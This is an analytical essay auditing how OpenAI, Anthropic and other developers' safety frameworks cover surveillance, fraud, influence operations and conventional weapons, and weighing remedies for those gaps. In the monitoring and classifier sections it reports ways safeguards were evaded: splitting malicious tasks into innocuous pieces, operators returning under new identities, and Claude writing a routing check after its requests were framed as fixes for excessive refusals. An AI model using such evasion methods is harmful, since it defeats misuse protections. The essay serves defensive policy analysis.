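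OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described efforts to silence dissidents in China and abroad, and said that local police teams used AI for monitoring and profiling. The teams mainly used open-weight models on their own computers, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

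Bans are more useful when a security service depends on the model for daily analysis. Anthropic found a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Losing access would interrupt that work, at least until the office found another model. Kimi K3's test results suggest that the office could switch without losing much quality on the easier tasks.

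### How surveillance scores on the checklist

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Yes | Yes |
| Listed risk | No | Not in the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Threshold | No | No |
| Test before release | None required | Capability tests exist, but none required |
| Dedicated safeguards | None in either framework | Detection based on past cases; classifier unclear |
| Rule for holding back release | No | No |

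Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids customers from using AI agents to track people's online activities or movements without notice or consent. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, lists a version of Anthropic's usage policy dated November 12, 2026, so an auditor should check the latest wording.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has a classifier for surveillance. Its study first describes the new classifiers as a response to misuse for both surveillance and weapons development, but the conclusion mentions only weapons. Anthropic also built detections for the methods it observed in individual surveillance cases, and these may catch the same operators if they return.

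### Whether state repression is a catastrophic risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe repression as a grave danger, but the frameworks in the table do not cover it. OpenAI says its mission requires disrupting authoritarian regimes that try to use AI to "coerce critics" or "surveil communities." Anthropic's chief executive has written that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for China's military and security ministry, partly for surveillance and repression.

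The best argument for including surveillance is the one Mowshowitz made about persuasion, that some harms damage people's ability to respond. Journalists, courts and opposition parties normally correct government abuses, and they are among those a repressive state watches most closely. A developer can't reliably correct the harm either, since a ban may leave the surveillance system running. Repression therefore seems to fit OpenAI's "irremediable" criterion better than most fraud does. It could also count as "net new" where AI makes it much cheaper.

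OpenAI's severity criterion is a bigger obstacle. It counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a government could imprison 100,000 people for their opinions without clearly meeting it. Few people would call that harm minor, which is a reason to question the criterion.

The strongest objection is that governments don't need a frontier model to repress people. The Chinese police reports describe hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and a state with those resources can hire programmers or use open-weight models, so holding back a new release would barely affect it. This argument is persuasive for China but less so for Mali, where one consultant with a Claude subscription built a national system. A poorer state may gain much more from a model than a rich one.

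A developer would also have to decide which governments count as repressive. Police in democracies intercept calls and search for suspects, and some want to use AI for this work. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance frustrated US law enforcement agencies and angered the Trump administration. Even OpenAI's investigators searched social media for matching hashtags and accounts to check the Chinese user's claims.

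SiliconANGLE suggests distinguishing lawful surveillance, which targets particular people for a reason, from mass surveillance, which covers everyone. This avoids having to rank governments. Lakana 360 would count as mass surveillance, and it was also designed to get around Mali's own law. But the distinction concerns how a customer uses a model, so it works better as a rule for customers than as a capability threshold.

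A threshold could instead depend on how cheaply and accurately a model identifies and locates people. Anthropic has shown that developers can test this. Such a threshold would probably not have applied to the Malian consultant, who needed a programmer.

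## Telling a deliberate gap from an organizational default

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave surveillance out of their main risk frameworks, and neither has published a specific reason. People at each company may have weighed the danger and decided that bans and investigations were enough, or the question may never have come up. Anyone who wants the gap closed has to answer the company's reasoning if the omission was deliberate, but may only need to raise the question if it wasn't.

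A deliberate gap is thin coverage that results from a decision the developer has given a reason for. A default gap results from inherited categories, legal wording or the way a company divides its work, and the developer has shown no decision behind it. Either kind of gap can be acceptable or unacceptable, since a company can decide badly and a harm that everyone overlooked may turn out to be minor.

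### Five markers of a deliberate gap

An outsider can look for five signs that a developer chose to leave a harm thinly covered.

1. The developer published a reason when it made the choice.
2. It applied the same criteria to other harms. A company that excludes fraud because the losses build up slowly, for example, should not track another harm that builds up just as slowly.
3. It named a substitute, such as a usage policy or a team that investigates misuse.
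4. It said what would make it reopen the question, such as a test result or a scheduled review.
5. Tests or staff show that the substitute exists.

The published reason matters most. Developers investigate scams whether or not they have ever considered a threshold for fraud, so having investigators doesn't show that the gap was a choice. A gap counts as deliberate if the developer gave its reason at the time and the public evidence meets at least two of the other markers. It counts as a default if the developer gave no reason and some sign shows how the gap arose without a decision. A gap with neither a reason nor such a sign is unexplained.

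A reason isn't enough by itself, because some reasons would excuse almost any omission. The Canadian developer Cohere leaves nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI out of its framework because, it says, studies of these risks lack mature methods. A company could say the same about most new dangers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) quote Cohere's explanation in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* but give the company only 10% for justifying its exclusions.

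Checking for evidence of tests or staff helps avoid relying on promises that a developer hasn't acted on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 revision, points out that OpenAI's first framework promised independent audits of its test results and that the company ignored this commitment.

### OpenAI's decision on nuclear weapons

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is a useful benchmark because the company explained it unusually well. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the categories it tracks and into a Research Category, which has no thresholds. It explained in the same document that basic information about weapon design is public, but that building a working weapon requires extensive classified expertise, fissile uranium or plutonium, and specialized equipment. OpenAI added that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons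 development outside a classified setting, which presumably also makes it hard for the company to design a good test.

Instead, OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests those refusals. Its Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the findings on each Research Category and considers whether they justify changing the framework. If a model could significantly speed up secret work on a nuclear weapon, OpenAI's listed response is to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

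The decision therefore has a published reason, a named substitute and a way to reopen the question. The evidence that the substitute exists is weaker, because OpenAI's framework describes the company's refusal tests but doesn't give results.

Whether OpenAI applied its criteria evenly is also debatable. It tracks biological weapons, which also require materials and practical skill, although nuclear weapons differ in requiring classified knowledge and fissile material. The same reasons apply poorly to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and don't need fissile material. OpenAI calls the radiological risk "related but distinct" and prioritizes nuclear research because a nuclear attack would probably do more harm. Even in this well-documented case, the radiological part of the gap seems to have followed from the decision about nuclear weapons.

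A deliberate gap can also become a default over time. In May 2026, OpenAI repeated its reasoning on nuclear risk almost word for word in its legal framework, 13 months after first publishing it. Reviewers may have found nothing new, or someone may have copied the paragraph without reviewing it.

### Verdicts on the five kinds of misuse

The table applies the five markers mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. The confidence levels show how well public documents support each verdict. They can't rule out an unpublished company decision.

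| Kind of misuse | Developer | Verdict | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | OpenAI | Deliberate | Reason and substitutes published in April 2025 | High |
| Influence operations | Anthropic | Unexplained | Only a general statement about scope | Low |
| Influence operations | Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | Unexplained | No justification found by Stelling and colleagues | Medium |
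| Fraud | OpenAI | Default | Lost its place when persuasion left the framework | Medium |
| Fraud | Anthropic | Unexplained | Only a general statement about scope | Medium |
| Attacks on infrastructure | OpenAI | Default | Folded into cybersecurity, with no reason for omitting industrial tests | Medium |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Anthropic | Unexplained | No hacking threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Low |
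| Conventional weapons | Anthropic | Default, partly corrected | Classifiers added after investigators found misuse | Medium |
| Conventional weapons | OpenAI | Unexplained | No reason published | Medium |
| Surveillance | OpenAI, Anthropic | Unexplained | No specific reason published | Medium |

Some developers have no such gap, at least on paper. Meta's framework lists large-scale fraud, and Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

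**Influence operations.** OpenAI clearly chose to remove persuasion from its framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society. It pointed to its usage rules and investigations, its support for state laws on labeling AI-generated content, and its role in C2PA, a group that sets a technical standard for recording where content came from. Its threat reports show that it does carry out these investigations.

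OpenAI was less careful about applying its criteria evenly. In the same document it made AI self-improvement a tracked category, explaining that the risk was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, even though the consequences would be hard to predict. It did not go through the criteria in this way for persuasion, whose consequences are also hard to predict. It also did not make persuasion a Research Category, so persuasion could be tracked again only under a general promise to update the tracked categories periodically or after significant new information. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the removal but expresses some concern about models' ability to manipulate and deceive.

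**Fraud.** When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it removed the category closest to fraud. The substitutes it named mostly concern politics and public opinion, which suggests that nobody considered scams separately. Confidence in this reading is only medium because OpenAI may have meant its reason for excluding persuasion to cover fraud as well.

Anthropic has given only a general reason for its policy's narrow scope, which is to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks the company prioritizes most. The passage giving this reason appears in both the February 2026 version and the July one. In it, Anthropic offers its usage policy and societal research as other ways of addressing all the omitted harms together, so the passage doesn't show that anyone considered fraud in particular.

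OpenAI probably meant its cybersecurity category to cover attacks on infrastructure. When explaining its Critical threshold for hacking, it mentions the danger of attackers "hacking military or industrial systems." But OpenAI doesn't explain why its published tests concentrate on breaking into software rather than on helping someone damage the equipment. The simplest explanation is that it started with the cybersecurity category and designed tests for the skills that the name suggests.

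Anthropic's gap is harder to interpret. Anthropic calls cybersecurity one of the best-studied risks from AI misuse, so ignorance can't explain why its Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out hacking. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues mentioned but did not score. For both hacking and influence operations, an auditor might find a threshold there or a reason for omitting one.

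For conventional weapons, the best evidence of an organizational default is Anthropic's own account. The company says it built its weapons classifiers after identifying misuse of Claude, which suggests that investigators' discoveries prompted the new protection, rather than an earlier risk assessment.

Alternatively, Anthropic may not have needed these classifiers earlier. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat-intelligence work, said that models a year ago "just wouldn't be as good" at optimizing drones or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In Anthropic's simulated drone tests, its strongest model did far better than its weakest, which is consistent with this explanation.

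But Anthropic handled biology differently. Its tests found that older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic says it therefore gave those models less stringent safeguards, aimed mostly at novices, and strengthened the safeguards once it could no longer be sure that newer models were below that level. For conventional weapons, it published capability tests only after it had found the misuse. Klein may be right about the models, but he too gave his explanation afterward.

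Anthropic published one earlier reason that touches on weapons. It tests automated AI research before weapons research partly because AI research is easier to assess. That explains a delay in measuring whether AI could replace top weapons researchers, but not the lack of a threshold for helping a small group build a guided rocket. The drone tests suggest that Anthropic can measure at least some of that help.

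**Surveillance.** OpenAI has not published an argument for excluding surveillance on the grounds that repression may not meet its severity criterion. An outsider could easily construct that argument, but could construct a similar one for almost any omission, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the gap is deliberate. Surveillance is absent from the categories that developers share, which makes a default plausible at both companies, but there is no direct sign of how either gap arose.

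### How well developers justify their exclusions

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk-management organization, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. Under criterion 1.1.2, they assessed whether each developer had clearly justified and documented the risks it left out. To score well, a developer needs to support each exclusion with scientific literature, a transparent account of its own threat modeling, or the views of named outside experts. It gets further credit for saying what would make it start monitoring an excluded risk.

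| Score for justified exclusions | Developers | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 | Partly addressed, with few details |
| 10% | Meta, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere | Barely acknowledged |
| 0% | Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic, Naver | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's lead and its main weakness in the study both fit the nuclear and persuasion cases. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't explain why the excluded categories don't meet them.

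The scores should be read with some caution. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company. Google DeepMind's 10% is also hard to reconcile with the scoring rules, which allow credit to a developer that covers all the main risks and breaks loss of control down into more specific dangers. Elsewhere in the paper, Stelling and colleagues praise Google DeepMind for doing both.

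A bigger limitation is that the scores don't cover most of the harms in question. The main risks listed for chatbots are cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. The list omits fraud, conventional weapons and surveillance, so a developer could earn full marks for justified exclusions without mentioning any of the three. The scores are direct evidence about influence operations, but otherwise show only whether a company habitually explains its omissions. The study seems to have adopted much the same categories as the companies it assessed.

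### How a gap can arise without a decision

The evidence is strongest for **inherited categories**. All three categories that OpenAI tracks today come from its first framework. OpenAI narrowed CBRN to biology and chemistry, kept cybersecurity, and split self-improvement off from model autonomy.

Anthropic also kept the same four thresholds between its February and July 2026 policies. In that time, it renamed the one on sabotage, redefined the one on new chemical and biological weapons, and twice revised the one on automated research, but added none. Its staff were evidently paying close attention to the existing thresholds. One could also read these revisions as repeated chances to add fraud or surveillance, which would make the omission look more like a choice.

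Version histories are poor evidence of whether a gap is deliberate because they record only changes. In its change log, Anthropic explains why it stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. OpenAI explains why it moved nuclear weapons and persuasion. A harm that was never in a framework produces no entry when it stays out, so fraud, influence operations and surveillance don't appear in Anthropic's log entries from 2023 to May 2026. The log would look the same whether Anthropic had never considered these harms or had privately considered and rejected them.

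Developers also borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria and that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes an emerging consensus around CBRN weapons, advanced hacking and autonomous AI, and notes that every member's framework covers at least two of the three. The companies' agreement is weaker evidence that their priorities are right if they reached it partly by reading each other's documents.

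The choice of threat modeling method can reinforce this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start with a known type of catastrophe and ask how AI could contribute, or start with a model's abilities and ask how people could misuse them. Analysts who start with a pandemic or a financial crash are unlikely to arrive at dating scams, while those who start with a model's ability to keep up thousands of friendly conversations might get there quickly. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches, but few companies promise to search for new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve developers 10% or less for having a process to do so before release. Meta, which lists fraud, scored highest for monitoring new risks after release, at 63%, though one company's example can't establish a causal link between the two.

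**Legal lists** can preserve a gap but probably did not create these gaps. The four categories in OpenAI's legal framework match those in the EU's Code of Practice. But OpenAI had settled its tracked categories in April 2025, before the EU published the Code that July and before California passed SB 53. Lawmakers had also drawn on the companies' voluntary frameworks, so a category that developers left out at the start could be missing from the law, and then from the documents they write to comply with it. Legal lists can also add a category, as manipulation's return at OpenAI shows.

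**Separate teams** are a plausible cause, but there is much less evidence for this explanation. The theory is that one group handles catastrophic risks and writes thresholds, while another handles everyday abuse and bans accounts, so nobody asks whether an everyday abuse needs a threshold. Anthropic has separate teams for testing dangerous capabilities and investigating misuse, but they aren't neatly divided by subject, since the investigators also handle biology and hacking.

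The teams also exchange findings. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* says that investigators' discoveries lead to better classifiers, policies and product safeguards. In the weapons case, the investigators found the misuse, the company's Safeguards team built classifiers, and its Frontier Red Team published capability tests. It is unclear whether such findings also reach the people who write thresholds. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy can't show whether they do, because it dates from July 2026, two months before Anthropic published the weapons cases.

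OpenAI's post-release monitoring formally contributes to risk assessments under the legal framework, so a route exists at least in policy. Job descriptions could show whether anyone's duties include proposing new categories, and former employees could say whether such proposals were acted on. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, so its former staff should be a more useful source.

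Three other causes are possible. Governments may encourage companies to focus on threats that already concern national security agencies, such as nuclear weapons. Companies may share advisers. The nonprofit SecureBio, for example, helped develop xAI's biological threat model and tested OpenAI's safeguards. Companies may also favor risks that are easy to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that it tests AI research before other fields for this reason.

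### Objections to judging from outside

Outsiders can't see internal memos, so a gap that looks like a default may be a careful decision, and the verdicts can't rule that out. Keeping a classifier's workings secret can protect people, but a fraudster would learn little from an explanation of why fraud has no capability threshold. A company that has such an explanation can publish it and change the verdict.

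Companies can also write their reasons after making a choice. Requiring a reason from the time of the choice helps, but even that may not be the real one. OpenAI published its five criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, so it could have chosen criteria that persuasion would fail. It based the criteria partly on a framework that Meta had published two months earlier, which is some evidence against this, but Meta included large-scale fraud under similar criteria. The public evidence shows that OpenAI made a decision and gave a reason, but not that this reason persuaded its leaders.

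It would also be unreasonable to expect a company to explain every harm it leaves out, since the list is endless. It is more reasonable to expect an explanation for harms that the company already bans and that its own investigators keep finding. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report has separate sections on fraud, influence operations, surveillance and conventional weapons. Anthropic could add a paragraph on each to its next risk report without much work.

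### What reviewers with inside access could check

Reviewers who can read internal documents could resolve some of the unexplained cases. OpenAI says it documents the reports sent to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Under its legal framework, OpenAI also writes a justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. A reviewer could check whether and when these documents first mention fraud and surveillance. Drafts of the 2025 framework would be even more informative, because they could show whether someone proposed a category and who removed it.

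Anthropic has a formal process for outside review, in which reviewers receive its risk reports with only legally necessary redactions and publish their conclusions. Anthropic requires a review when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request other reviews.

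A weakness of these reviews, however, is that reviewers are told to judge whether a report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks," so they could complete the task without asking about a risk that Anthropic never identified. They are still free to raise such a risk, as long as they don't disclose confidential information. Each risk report has to set out the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Reviewers could start by asking Anthropic to apply those criteria to surveillance, then compare the answer with how it treats biology.

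Reviewers could also ask how many people work on each kind of misuse, whether the company has run unpublished capability tests, and whether any investigator has proposed a new threshold. The dates of any documents provided in response would matter as much as their content. A memo comparing likely fraud losses with OpenAI's severity criterion would make the gap look deliberate if it was written before April 2025, but not if it was written after the reviewers asked.

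## Ways to close a gap and what each costs

Someone who has found a gap can press for several remedies. The developer controls most of them, and banks, suppliers or governments control the others.

| Remedy | Does it act before harm? | Cost to legitimate users | Can outsiders verify it? | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the domain to the framework | Yes, if tests and safeguards follow | None directly, though releases may slip | The text, but not the company's judgments | A listing with no threshold |
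| Removing training material | Yes | Weaker help with related honest work | Only in part | The model fills in what is missing |
| Dedicated classifiers | Yes | Blocked requests | Yes, by sending test requests | Users split up or disguise the task |
| Account-level monitoring | Often only after the first victims | Less privacy | Hardly | Banned users come back |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Yes | Paperwork, delay and exclusion | In part | Stolen identities and resellers |
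| Sharing intelligence | Sometimes, at the second company | Small, unless a report is wrong | Hardly | Companies outside the arrangement |
| Defenses outside the AI industry | Often | Slower payments and purchases | Often | Nobody wants to pay for them |

### Adding a category, and the case against it

Anyone can check whether a developer has added a category to its framework by reading the text, but the addition doesn't prevent misuse by itself. OpenAI's legal framework lists manipulation without tiers, so the listing does little to prevent a model's release. An auditor who asks for a category should also ask for a test and a threshold.

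The case for leaving a domain out is that each added category draws staff and attention from the others. For each one, a company has to work out how the harm could happen, design a test, set a threshold and build safeguards, then repeat much of this for every new model. The demands rise sharply when a model gets close to a threshold. After the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs that Astra might be Critical for hacking, OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems, which it said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." A company that faced the same demands in five domains at once might not meet any of them well.

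In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar argument for the narrow scope of its members' agreement to share intelligence. It argues that a narrow scope brings together the technical teams that work on a problem, whereas a vague one buries them in information they can't use. This reasoning applies fairly well to frameworks, since a committee that has to read ten risk assessments before a release will probably read each one less carefully than if it had three.

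Developers don't publish the resources they spend on each category, so it is unclear how much attention a new one would take. Fraud investigators and virologists can't easily do each other's jobs, so adding fraud need not weaken the biology team much. But the categories compete for senior managers' time and for the short period between the end of training and the launch. Where a test already exists, as with Anthropic's drone simulations, running it on the next model should take far less work than designing it did.

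A developer has good reason to leave a domain out if no test result would change what the developer does. If a result might lead it to warn banks or add monitoring, it could run the test and publish the score without making the release depend on that score.

### Removing dangerous training material

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning something harmful. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the model's results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

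| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3, but they doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That might matter in an attack where every step has to work. However, an attacker who found the released model too weak could download DeepSeek's instead.

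One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how models can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material. Users can also restore the missing knowledge by pasting it into a request or training the model further. Filtering should work better for knowledge that is rare and self-contained, such as an unusual recipe, than for a general skill.

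The harm to honest users is hard to measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, so it is still good at coding after the cuts. But the cuts may have made it less useful to people who look for flaws to fix them. Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't measure what the cuts achieved without the uncut version, which Moonshot did not release.

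### Classifiers

A classifier can stop a harmful answer before anyone uses it. Outsiders can test the classifier by sending it requests, preferably with the developer's permission through a researcher program or a bug bounty.

The rarer the harm, the more honest conversations a classifier wrongly flags for each harmful one it catches. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a classifier catches 90% of the fraud while wrongly flagging 1% of honest conversations. It would flag about 110 honest conversations for every fraudulent one it caught. The developer could send flagged conversations to human reviewers instead of blocking them, but the Forum notes that human review is slow, hard to expand and intrusive.

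Classifiers are also less reliable when someone divides a task into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who spread work on malware across 16 free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into small web-development jobs.

### Monitoring accounts and banning them

Monitoring can put those pieces back together, but the developer has to keep records of what customers do. Many customers would rather it didn't, and some businesses have contracts under which their data isn't kept at all. After Anthropic banned the accounts it found, users of the reseller platform that served chikungunya researchers kept reaching Claude through companies with such contracts.

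The platform's operator returned within days of the ban. Within weeks, its developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. They also added a check that ran before each update and failed if a sensitive biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

Bans do little against a persistent operator unless the developer gets much faster at spotting the same people again. For example, if a developer takes two weeks to find an operator who needs three days to come back after each ban, the operator is active 14 days out of every 17, or 82% of the time. Cutting detection time to one day would reduce that to 25%.

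Fast monitoring costs money. OpenAI's internal monitoring runs lightweight detectors on all the activity it covers and passes anything suspicious to detectors that use more computing. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. That figure comes from training and testing OpenAI's own models, so the overhead for monitoring customers could be higher or lower.

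### Identity checks and vetted access

Identity checks are meant to make it harder for banned users to return. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban users who don't provide it. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but it still burdens people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and some journalists.

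These checks fail when the person who passes them isn't the person using the model. Resellers create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In another case, criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen access key for about three weeks, and a check on the key's rightful owner would have found nothing wrong.

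A developer can go further and limit access to users it chooses. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and security companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026), no AI company had handled a new model this way before. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

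There is some evidence that the restriction worked. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic caught seven Chinese AI companies harvesting answers from its public models to train their own. It saw no such attempt against Mythos Preview, though attackers may have tried without being noticed, or not bothered while easier models were available.

Restricted release puts everyone without access at a disadvantage. A small hospital or water company, for example, gets no direct help from the model and has to wait for its suppliers to fix their software. The developer also decides who counts as a defender, and outsiders can judge those choices only if the developer publishes them.

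Vetting can also reduce the burden of safeguards on honest users. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted security companies and researchers, and in June it made the model more permissive for authorized work, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The company can refuse more requests from the public if professionals can use the vetted model instead. This works best when the honest users are few and can prove what they do.

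### Sharing intelligence between companies

An operator banned by one company can try another. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Fable model because the model's safeguards got in the way. It switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that its staff thought had weaker safeguards. Companies can make such moves less rewarding by sharing what they know.

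Six frontier AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have had a formal information-sharing agreement since March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and plan to try sharing with companies outside the Forum. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (its examples are CBRN weapons, hacking and model autonomy). It would cover a jailbreak that fraudsters use, but probably not a list of accounts writing romance scams without a jailbreak.

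Companies can share such findings outside the agreement, as Anthropic did with the dating apps. The Forum says a formal arrangement protects trade secrets and keeps members within competition law, so extending the agreement to fraud could make sharing more routine. The main danger for honest users is that one company's mistake could lead several others to ban them. Outsiders can't check how often this happens, because the exchanges are confidential.

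### Defenses outside the AI industry

Some defenses work no matter which model the attacker uses. The Forum's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for disease, and tools that find flaws in critical infrastructure. It gives no examples for fraud, but banks can delay suspicious transfers and close mule accounts.

These measures can be easier to verify than a developer's monitoring, because regulators can inspect banks and require them to publish what they reimburse. Honest people face delayed transfers and extra questions. The usual weakness is that the organizations best able to act don't bear most of the losses, and a developer can't make them act.

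### What open-weight models leave for one company to do

The developer of an open-weight model can use only remedies that it applies before release, such as filtering the training data, and it can't recall copies people have downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that these models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

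Open-weight models also limit what a developer of closed models can achieve. If Anthropic blocks a request that a free model can handle equally well, it mostly sends the user elsewhere. Its safeguards prevent harm only to the extent that its own model is better, cheaper or easier to use. That advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable on long hacking tasks than the open-weight models the company had tested before.

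Copying a stronger model can shrink the advantage faster. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of those answers concern either subject. The stronger model's safeguards don't carry over.

A single company's safeguards are still useful, because a delay of several months gives defenders time to prepare. But the delay helps much more in some domains than in others, and that should affect which remedy an auditor asks for.

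### Choosing a remedy for fraud

For fraud, the best choice is to monitor at the account level and share the findings quickly with banks, platforms and other developers. The clearest evidence appears across accounts, as it did with the dating apps. Acting late also does less harm here than in other domains. When an operation cheats people week after week, stopping it in the second week still prevents most of the loss because most of the victims have not yet been cheated.

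The other remedies fit scams poorly. A scam consists mainly of ordinary conversation, so there is no body of dangerous knowledge to remove. Vetting users would be impractical because it would mean deciding who may write friendly messages. Identity checks make sense only for customers who send huge numbers of messages. A developer could reasonably ask a business like the dating-app studio who it is and whether its users know they are talking to a machine.

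Open-weight models are already good enough for many scams, so the evidence has to reach the people who can stop the payment. Developers should also measure how well new models run scams, mainly to give banks early warning.

### Choosing a remedy for conventional weapons

Safeguards against weapons programs need to act before the developer bans an account, because code that steers a missile still works after the ban. The rocket group in Yemen still had its offline simulation tools after Anthropic banned it. The better choice is a classifier that blocks the most clearly military requests, combined with vetted access for organizations with a legitimate need to make them.

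Vetting is practical for conventional weapons because there are far fewer legitimate users. Defense contractors and aerospace laboratories can show who they are, while someone who wants help writing a friendly message has no credentials to show. A classifier limited to functions such as homing in on a target or triggering a warhead would rarely affect students and drone hobbyists, but the developer would still have to decide which countries' armies to give access to.

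A single company's safeguards also delay weapons programs longer than they delay scammers. The open-weight Kimi K3 was far behind Opus 5 in Anthropic's drone simulations, so a group that loses access to the best closed models loses a lot of capability. An open-weight model could catch up within a year. The main barrier would then be getting materials and manufacturing equipment, which Anthropic expects to keep constraining many groups for now. Export controls and supplier checks would matter more at that point than anything a developer could do.

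Neither part of this remedy would do much about a person planning a shooting. Monitoring across conversations and a clear rule for calling the police matter more in that case. An auditor should therefore ask for separate remedies for weapons programs and lone attackers, even if the developer's usage policy puts both under "weapons".
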